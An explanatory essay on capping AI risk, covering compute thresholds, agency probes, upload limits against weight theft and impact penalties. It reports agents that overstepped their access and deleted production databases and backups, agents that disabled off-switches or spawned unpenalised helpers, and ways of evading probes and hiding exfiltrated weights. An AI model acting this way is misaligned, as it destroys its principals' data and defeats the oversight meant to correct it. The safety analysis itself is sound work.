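The two prohibitions differ by a factor of 1,000, and neither is based on a measurement of harm. The 80-joule threshold for head impacts has some connection to injury, though the data are doubtful, but nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligent model. The treaty's drafters chose caution because they think superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. They also ask how governments should respond if the chance were "only" 10%. If a single failure could be that bad, a low ceiling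 may be justified even if it stops many harmless models, though this argument won't persuade someone who thinks the risk is negligible.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced this bill on 23 September 2026. It combines a temporary pause that includes a compute figure with a permanent ban based on descriptions of what a system can do.

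The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to the section-by-section summary cited in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, so the compute figure would serve as a threshold for regulation instead of a ceiling. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

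The permanent ban covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, set a lower threshold for the first kind, including systems that only match human performance across "a broad range" of domains or that somebody could easily modify to do so.

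The bill would also ban systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and gives hacking into computers as another. Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

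Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill's ban on certain traits would outlaw AI that already exists. In their press release, the sponsors described today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The pause does exempt smaller models, but according to Reason, the ban does not.

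The objection seems right about the wording. Nearly any capable language model can deceive a human in some circumstances, and the list of traits does not specify how often or how well. The US assault weapons ban of 1994 also defined some of the guns it banned by their features, but an inspector could see whether a rifle had a folding stock. Testers would have to look for a capacity to deceive, and a model that failed to deceive them might still deceive somebody else.

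Vague definitions of traits matter more when the penalties are severe. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the two call the "corporate death penalty". According to Reason, a reckless violation would be enough. A developer can stop a training run before it reaches 10²⁵ operations, but often cannot tell beforehand which abilities the finished model will have.

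Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of AI companies supported the bill but thought it unlikely to pass in the Congress then sitting. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical and scientific progress. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement, or AI that repeatedly designs better AI. The skinny bill would need to define recursive self-improvement, because Reason found that the September bill used the term once and never defined it.

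### Why regulators can measure compute

A developer has to know roughly how much compute a training run will use, because it has to reserve and pay for the chips. An inspector can check the estimate from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Like weighing a drone, this check does not require the inspector to understand how the system makes decisions.

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need many scarce chips. If an H100 achieves 40% of its top speed in practice, 16,000 of them reach 10²⁵ operations in 18 days, while a single server with eight would take about a century. The treaty draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, so a faster run would have to use a cluster that inspectors know about.

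A company that owns 16,000 chips could exceed a legal ceiling on compute by running them for another month, so the ceiling would not be a hard limit. Aguirre wants controls built into the chips so that they stop working unless permission is renewed. That would be closer to a hard limit like the ultralight's five-gallon tank, provided that nobody could tamper with the chips.

### How quickly a fixed ceiling loses its meaning

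A drone's weight will mean the same thing in ten years, but a given amount of compute produces a better model each year because researchers find more efficient methods. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every h months, then after t months a fixed ceiling allows as much as this multiple of it once did:

2^(t ÷ h)

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that h was about 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. The last row of the table is a hypothetical case in which progress is twice as fast as the paper's central estimate.

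| Halving time | Effect of one year | Time until the ceiling allows ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 47 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 17 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 13 months |

At the central estimate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would fit under the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ within seven years. Regulators would have to cut the ceiling by about 65% every year to keep the abilities of permitted models steady.

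Individual models can far exceed the average rate of improvement. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 beat the largest Llama 3.1 model on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training compute, five months after Llama 3.1's release. This comparison exaggerates the general trend, because Meta had chosen a simple design that was not especially efficient. Even so, the EU's threshold automatically covered the Llama model but not the stronger DeepSeek-V3.

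Later work suggests that the average is uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past gain came from a change in model design whose advantage grows with compute, and that small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If that pattern continues, a low ceiling should remain a meaningful limit for longer than a high one, which favours the treaty's lower ceiling over Aguirre's.

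Reason reports that in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The estimate makes the last row of the table easier to believe, though it doesn't measure efficiency, because the models may also have used more compute.

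Ordinary models also grow past fixed thresholds. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would be trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. A threshold meant for a few exceptional models would then cover much of the industry. Raising it would reduce paperwork but also exempt models more capable than those that first caused concern.

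#### Distillation and computation at run time

A developer can also get around a training ceiling by distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek improved several small models this way with about 800,000 examples. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training a model with 32 billion parameters on them once would take about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundredth of the treaty's limit on further training. A law could also count the larger model's compute, but this would not help if anyone could already download the larger model.

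Many recent models also do more of their computation after training, writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer or making many attempts and choosing the best. A model that makes 100 attempts at a problem uses about 100 times as much computation as one that answers once, and none of this computation counts towards a training ceiling. Aguirre's second ceiling would cover it in principle, but a company could spread the attempts over several data centres, so the law would have to define what counts as one system.

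The treaty draft also restricts research into more efficient training, to slow the erosion of the compute ceiling. This closes a real gap but is harder to enforce. Compute is attractive to regulate largely because inspectors can count chips in a building, and they would struggle to detect a researcher working out a better training method on a whiteboard.

### A ceiling on agency

Compute is at best an indirect measure of danger, since a model can be large and harmless. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to limit something closer to the danger itself. They are concerned with AI that deceives people or resists shutdown, and they argue that its agency is the source of such behaviour. They treat agency as separate from intelligence, so a very capable model could have little of it. They divide it into three dimensions:

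- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding from one task to another.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions instead of asking a person.
- Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

Boddy and Joseph would read each dimension of agency from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to give a score. Yida Chen and colleagues had already used such probes to read a chatbot's assumptions about its user, including age and education, and to let the user change them. Boddy and Joseph would train probes on multi-step scenarios for each dimension and use them to create "agency sliders".

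Each slider would have a target between −1 and 1. One probe would measure, say, goal persistence, and another would supply a direction v in which to push the activations h:

h ← h + α × v

A controller would adjust the strength of the push, α, until the measured score reached the target. Boddy and Joseph define an α of 1 as the push that moves the score by one standard deviation on a fixed set of test scenarios. They intend a given α to mean the same thing in every model, as a kilogram does for every drone.

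Regulators could then set different limits for different uses. An agent in critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, so that it would work reliably without ignoring its operators. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher scores. The law would prohibit further development or deployment of agents above a certain level of agency, a ceiling that Boddy and Joseph compare to emission standards and limits on nuclear material.

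Boddy and Joseph do not report testing this proposed measurement, and they acknowledge that the approach needs validation across different uses and agent designs. They also do not suggest a figure for the ceiling or a way to combine the three scores into one level, so a regulator could not yet write the rule.

#### Doubts about the probes

Boddy and Joseph expect probes to be harder to deceive than tests of a model's output, because they read its internal state. Research on similar methods gives reasons for doubt. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues (2024) found inputs that made a model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless to a probe, in one case cutting the probe's detection rate from 100% to zero. An outside attacker designed those inputs, so the result does not show that a model would evade a probe on its own, but a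 legal limit has to withstand attackers too.

Pushing activations also has inconsistent effects. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that the same push affected some inputs much more than others, and sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. The controller could correct for this only if the score was accurate. Otherwise, it would lower the score to the legal ceiling but might leave the behaviour unchanged.

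A lower score would not always be safer. A model that refuses every request for help with a biological weapon has a rigid preference, and making it more flexible might weaken the refusal. Low persistence would not have stopped Anthropic's clean-up agent from deleting the wrong workloads, since its first attempt succeeded. Low persistence would also make agents less useful, because a programming agent that gives up at the first failed test cannot finish much work.

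The sliders would be a software limit, so they would work only when the developer or a trusted host runs the model. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can run it without the controller. Boddy and Joseph's ceiling would need either a ban on publishing such models or a way to build low agency into the parameters.

#### Other ways to measure autonomy

Researchers have also tried to measure autonomy without looking inside the model. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring the code that connects a model to its tools, based on what the agent can affect and how much human oversight the code provides. An inspector could do this without running the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs every step to an observer who can only watch or stop the agent. The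 developer chooses the level when designing the product, and a highly capable model can have the lowest level.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) studied how people use its programming agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The same model therefore had more autonomy with some users than with others, which no pre-release test could have measured.

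## Can a limit on capacity bound an AI agent's harm?

The harm inequality sets a bound by multiplying three numbers:

total harm ≤ number of units × actions per unit × greatest harm of one action

For light drones, the last number stays small. For AI agents, a budget can fix the number of actions if somebody counts the right ones. The other two numbers are harder to fix, and both may grow after the owner sets the limits.

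### One action can be enough

On 24 April 2026 the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database.

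The inequality still gives a bound in such cases, but the bound can be too high to be useful. Suppose an agent can leak a company's list of 200,000 customers in one action, at a cost of $10 per customer. The greatest harm from one action is then $2 million. A limit of 1,000 actions a day bounds the daily loss at $2 billion, and a limit of 10 bounds it at $20 million. If the company is worth $5 million, both bounds exceed its total value.

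Spending caps also fail to limit most of the damage. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) graded reports on the software site GitHub of failures by coding agents. System degradation appeared in 75.1% of them, data loss in 31.1% and security breaches in 18.5%, with some incidents involving more than one. Direct financial loss appeared in only 48 incidents, or about 9%, mostly because agents set up more computing capacity than the job needed. People file reports when something has gone wrong, so these figures show the kinds of damage but not how often agents cause it.

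Safeguards outside the agent can sometimes cap the harm of a single action. Another coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, but Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. If a company copies its database every hour to an account that the agent cannot reach, the harm from a deletion is limited to an hour's records and whatever the company loses while it restores the rest. Backups don't limit the harm when an agent leaks data, such as a customer list.

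### More agents, and more resources for each

A limit on each agent does not limit the agents' combined capacity unless something also limits the number of agents. Suppose a public website can handle 50,000 requests a second, and 1,000 people each run an agent limited to 100 requests a second. Each agent uses 0.2% of the site's capacity. Together they send 100,000 requests a second, and the site goes down although every agent has stayed within its limit.

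This example also shows that agents together can do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. The first 500 agents do no damage, but the 501st overloads the site. Anyone who tested a single agent and multiplied the result by 1,000 would have predicted no harm.

Within one owner's system, developers can prevent this by deducting each helper's budget from its parent's, as in the token contracts described earlier. That rule does not cover agents with different owners. The website could limit its total traffic, but that would also turn away ordinary visitors.

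An agent may also gain more access than its owner meant to give it. The PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system, when a credential did not match. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that the agent looked for a workaround and found an access token in an unrelated file. The company had restricted the agent's task without restricting the access it could gain while working.

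Money can grow in a similar way. For example, if an owner gives a trading agent $1,000 and lets it reinvest its profits, an agent that earns 5% a week controls about $12,600 after a year, nearly 13 times the original limit. The owner could prevent this by moving everything above $1,000 into an account that the agent cannot use. But owners who are pleased with an agent are more likely to raise its limit. If they double the limit every three months, it will be 16 times as high after a year, even though each increase may look reasonable when they make it.

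### Harm that others carry further

According to Tom's Hardware, the agent's call deleted the main PocketOS database, which caused the cloud provider's own system to wipe the backups. This kind of amplification also happens with physical machines (in the Los Angeles drone collision, most of the speed came from the aeroplane), but software is connected to far more things that can pass an effect on.

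Messages are the clearest case. Suppose, again for illustration, that an agent may publish one post a day, and that 100 people read a false rumour in it. Each reader passes the rumour to r other people on average, and so on. After n rounds of sharing, the number of people it has reached is:

100 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ)

Suppose an agent posts a rumour that reaches 100 people, and each person who hears it passes it on to an average of r new people. If r is 0.8, the rumour dies out after reaching about 500 people in total. If r is 1.2, it has reached about 22,500 after 20 rounds and is still spreading, even though the agent did the same thing in both cases. A cap on posts limits how many rumours the agent can start, but not how far each one spreads, because r depends on the readers and on how believable the rumour is.

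The harm inequality could include a factor for amplification, but someone would have to estimate its value. The value is close to one for a drone over an empty field, but nobody knows it in advance for an agent that can write to the public.

### A limit that does bind: data leaving the building

Capacity limits work much better when the quantity they limit is what causes the harm. One example is the theft of a model's weights, or parameters. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The weights of a leading model fill a very large file, and a thief working over the network has to transfer all of it out.

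Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a limit on the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If the weights take up S bytes, the limit is L bytes a day, the thief can use a share f of the outgoing traffic and can compress the weights by a factor c, the theft takes this many days:

T = S ÷ (L × f × c)

Anthropic has not published its limit, so the table assumes that the weights take up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and that a thief uses all the permitted traffic. The last column also assumes that the weights are compressed 16-fold. In *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika found that this was possible with little loss of quality.

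| Limit on outgoing data | Time to steal the weights | With 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| none, on a 10-gigabit-per-second connection | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1,000 GB a day | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| 10 GB a day | 100 days | 6 days |
| 1 GB a day | 2.7 years | 63 days |

The bound holds however clever the thief is, and it would also hold for an AI model that tried to copy itself out. At 10 gigabytes a day, security staff have at least six days to notice the theft, but if they take longer, the limit only delays it.

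The limit has to apply to the total data leaving the building. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a thief who controls 10,000 servers could take a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had a limit of 1 gigabyte a day and the building had none, the whole terabyte of weights would be gone in under two and a half hours. Unlike with agents that belong to many owners, the company can measure the total in one place, at the cable that leaves the building.

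Rinberg and colleagues also propose a way to reduce f, the share of traffic the thief can use. A thief could hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary replies by subtly changing their wording. A separate server therefore recomputes the replies and checks whether the model would have produced them. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable, which lengthens the one-day theft in the table to more than 200 days. With 16-fold compression, the theft would take about 12 days.

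#### What the service needs to send out

A low limit is only practical if the company's customers do not need much data. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates how much they would need from a hypothetical future model with 100 terabytes of weights. If the model wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, it would produce 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens, which at a tenth of a bit per token would fill 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. The company could then cap the total data that ever leaves at less than the size of the weights, so that even a thief who used the whole allowance could not take an uncompressed copy.

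The proposed way to get down to a tenth of a bit per token is to keep a weaker model, trained to imitate the strong one, on both sides of the barrier and send only the information needed to correct its guesses. Redwood's own small experiment got below one bit per token but suggested that reaching a tenth would need further measures. At one bit, the books would take up as much space as the weights. The post gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply prevent all theft that doesn't involve physically entering the data centre, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence.

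Anthropic called its own controls "preliminary" in 2025, and they still relied partly on security systems detecting unusual traffic, which they could then block. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, calls for hardware that caps the flow of data out even if nobody detects the theft. It is intended for AI companies that expect attacks by the most capable states, which Anthropic's 2025 measures were not meant to stop. Anything larger than the cap allows would have to leave on encrypted physical media, and the draft acknowledges that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

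Even a perfect limit on outgoing data protects only large files. At 10 gigabytes a day, sending out a 5-megabyte document that describes a new training method would take 43 seconds. An intruder could also use the model inside the data centre without copying out the weights, as the Redwood post acknowledges.

#### Limits between servers

A similar cap on data transfer between servers could enforce a ban on training large models, because servers exchange far more data during training than when they only answer users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured about 1 gigabyte a second between two servers during training and about 10 kilobytes a second while they answered requests. They suggest a limit of 1 megabyte a second. Among the permitted uses, image generation came closest to that limit, at about 700 kilobytes a second, and loading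 a model onto the servers briefly exceeded it.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried a training method that communicates less, which cut the data exchanged in one run from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At 1 megabyte a second, transferring 10 terabytes would take 116 days, and transferring 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours. They conclude that the limit still works against this method. However, better methods could shrink the gap further, because the amount of communication that training needs depends on the method, whereas stealing a file will always require moving it.

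### Penalising effects instead of limiting capacity

Most of the harms people want to prevent have no convenient physical point at which to impose a limit. Researchers have therefore tried to define the size of an agent's effects in general, so that a very capable agent could still leave the world mostly unchanged. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the aim as getting an AI to do its task and "do nothing else", and they concede that a formal definition has been hard to find.

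Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI this goal:

U = u − μ × R

Here u measures success at the task, R is a penalty for affecting the world, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. To calculate R, the AI compares the world it expects with the one it would expect if nobody had ever switched it on. One version compares the probabilities of millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The hope is that an AI could not take over the world without changing some of these probabilities.

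Armstrong and Levinstein think it would be unsafe to choose μ by starting so high that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI does something useful. A million small reductions might change nothing, and the next might take the AI straight to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe setting, since news that a powerful AI had acted could itself affect economic policy or the future of AI. They consider exempting the AI's messages from the penalty, but then a single message could be as dangerous as if there were no penalty.

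They also recognise that several low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, and they use this in a thought experiment about stopping an asteroid with a laser. One AI works out the laser's horizontal aim and another the vertical. Each assumes that the other is switched off, so it expects the laser to miss and its own answer to change nothing. Together, their answers aim the laser correctly and save the Earth. The arrangement fails if either AI can tell that the other is running, and agents that share a network usually can.

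#### What to compare the world with

The penalty depends heavily on the baseline, the state of the world that counts as no effect. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show how the simplest choices go wrong:

| Baseline | Example | Unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| the world when the agent started | a diner is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt | the agent takes the sushi away, because eating it would change the world |
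| the world if the agent had never acted | the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt | it collects the reward, then puts the vase back so that it breaks after all |
| the world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | the agent puts a vase on the belt, and it breaks two steps later | the agent escapes the penalty, because the vase is still whole when the comparison takes place |

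They use the third baseline but run both versions of the world forward, so that the penalty includes the delayed breakage. Armstrong has since argued in *Subagents and impact measures* that the first two baselines are also dynamically inconsistent, meaning the agent may later want to abandon a plan it now prefers.

The penalty also needs a measure of distance from the baseline. A simple one asks whether the agent could still get back to it, but then breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach every possible state s:

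d = average over all s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. A room with three vases, each either whole or broken, has eight possible states, and at the start the agent can reach all of them. Once it has broken one vase, it can no longer reach the four states in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. Breaking all three leaves only one reachable state, so the penalty is 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875. The penalty rises with the damage, but not in proportion to it. With a hundred vases, the penalty would still be 0.5 for breaking one and just under 1 for breaking them all.

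#### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises it for changing how well it could achieve them. Q_i(a) is how well it could achieve extra goal i after taking action a, and Q_i(∅) is the same after doing nothing:

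penalty(a) = sum over i of |Q_i(a) − Q_i(∅)|

scale = sum over i of Q_i(∅)

adjusted reward(a) = reward(a) − λ × penalty(a) ÷ scale

For example, an agent's task might be to free up disk space, and its three extra goals might be to produce a sales report, look up a customer and store a new video.

| Action | Reward | Sales report | Look up customer | Store video | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
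| do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| delete temporary files | 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 ÷ 25 = 0.04 |
| delete the customer database | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96 |

With no penalty, the agent deletes the database because that frees the most space. With λ at 0.67, the default value Turner and colleagues used, deleting the temporary files scores 0.8 − 0.03 = 0.77 and deleting the database scores 1.0 − 0.64 = 0.36, so the agent deletes the temporary files. Below a λ of about 0.22 it deletes the database, and above 20 it does nothing. The safe range for λ is wide here because there is a harmless way to do the job. If the database were the only thing on the disk, there would be no safe range, which is Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about μ.

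The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to achieve almost anything, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from avoiding shutdown.

The method was tested in five tiny grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without, for example, pushing a crate into a corner or disabling its own off-switch. The full version did this in all five, even though the extra goals were random, and in the crate world five random goals were enough. A version that looked only one step ahead still disabled the off-switch, because the shutdown came later than that. When λ was above 1, the agents never reached their goal.

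#### Agents that build other agents

An agent could evade such a penalty by building a second agent that has the same goal but no penalty. The original agent can then stay inactive indefinitely and incur no penalty, while the new one pursues the goal without restriction. Attainable utility preservation is especially vulnerable to this because it measures what the original agent could achieve. If the new agent gains power but holds the original one back, the original's measured abilities hardly change. A penalty based on facts about the world is harder to evade this way because the second agent's actions would still change those facts.

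A later response is to penalise increases in the agent's ability to achieve its own main goal, rather than random goals. Building a helper that pursues the main goal increases that ability, so it should incur the penalty. A drawback is that the owner often wants the agent to get better at its task.

Helpers are a practical concern with today's agents because starting one can take a single line of code. A shared budget kept outside the agent still covers the helpers' work, whereas an impact penalty relies on the agent's own predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein say they are not fully reassured about what happens to their penalty, R, if the AI alters the part of itself that calculates it.

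### Crude limits or better judgment

The best argument for crude limits is that they still work when the agent's judgment fails. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested what coding agents do when a user wrongly accuses them of a mistake. Without safeguards, they often confessed to errors they had not made and undid correct work. One safeguard blocked rollbacks and deletions until the agent cited evidence from the files or the user confirmed a second time. This cut the rate of wrongful corrections from 41.9% to 11.9%. A written instruction to look for evidence first prevented more false confessions but slightly fewer wrongful corrections.

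So the block improved the outcome more than it improved the agent. An agent could still get past it by citing evidence, and the block needs a list of which actions are irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes standard classes of reversibility for this purpose. Somebody still has to classify each tool correctly. For example, deleting a database can look reversible because there are backups, but it isn't if the same call deletes them too.

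*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that agents need to recognise when they have too little information to proceed, and hold back. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but by the time anyone notices an agent's mistake, the agent may have taken several more steps that depend on it. An early irreversible action can also rule out later corrections.

A crude block on irreversible actions cannot tell doubtful actions from the rest, and checking them all can take a lot of time. Suppose an agent attempts 200 irreversible actions a day and a person spends two minutes checking each, which adds up to nearly seven hours of work. If only ten of the actions are doubtful and the agent can tell which, the person can check just those in 20 minutes.

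It is doubtful that agents can tell. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small models to anticipate the effects of their tools. When a new task left it unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained versions had learned to ask. Larger models may do better, but the company would still be relying on the judgment that the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, try to set the level of caution automatically. They adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents, replacing the extra goals with scores from several weaker overseers, such as smaller models. An action incurs a penalty if the overseers score it very differently from a safe default, such as doing nothing. After each action, the system adjusts the weight on the penalty:

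new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss ranges from 0 for a safe action to 1 for a violation, α is the rate of violations the owner will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. With α at 5% and η at 1, a violation raises λ by 0.95 and each safe action lowers it by 0.05, so it takes 19 safe actions to cancel one violation. Over time, violations settle at or below one in 20 actions. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, violation rates came close to the targets, even when the coding agent deliberately worked against its overseers.

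This avoids much of the paralysis of a fixed penalty, but it controls how often violations happen, not how bad each one is. The system also learns from violations only after they happen. An owner might accept one badly written function in 20, but an agent that deleted the customer database once in 20 actions would meet the same target. Deleting the database therefore still needs a hard block or a backup the agent cannot reach.
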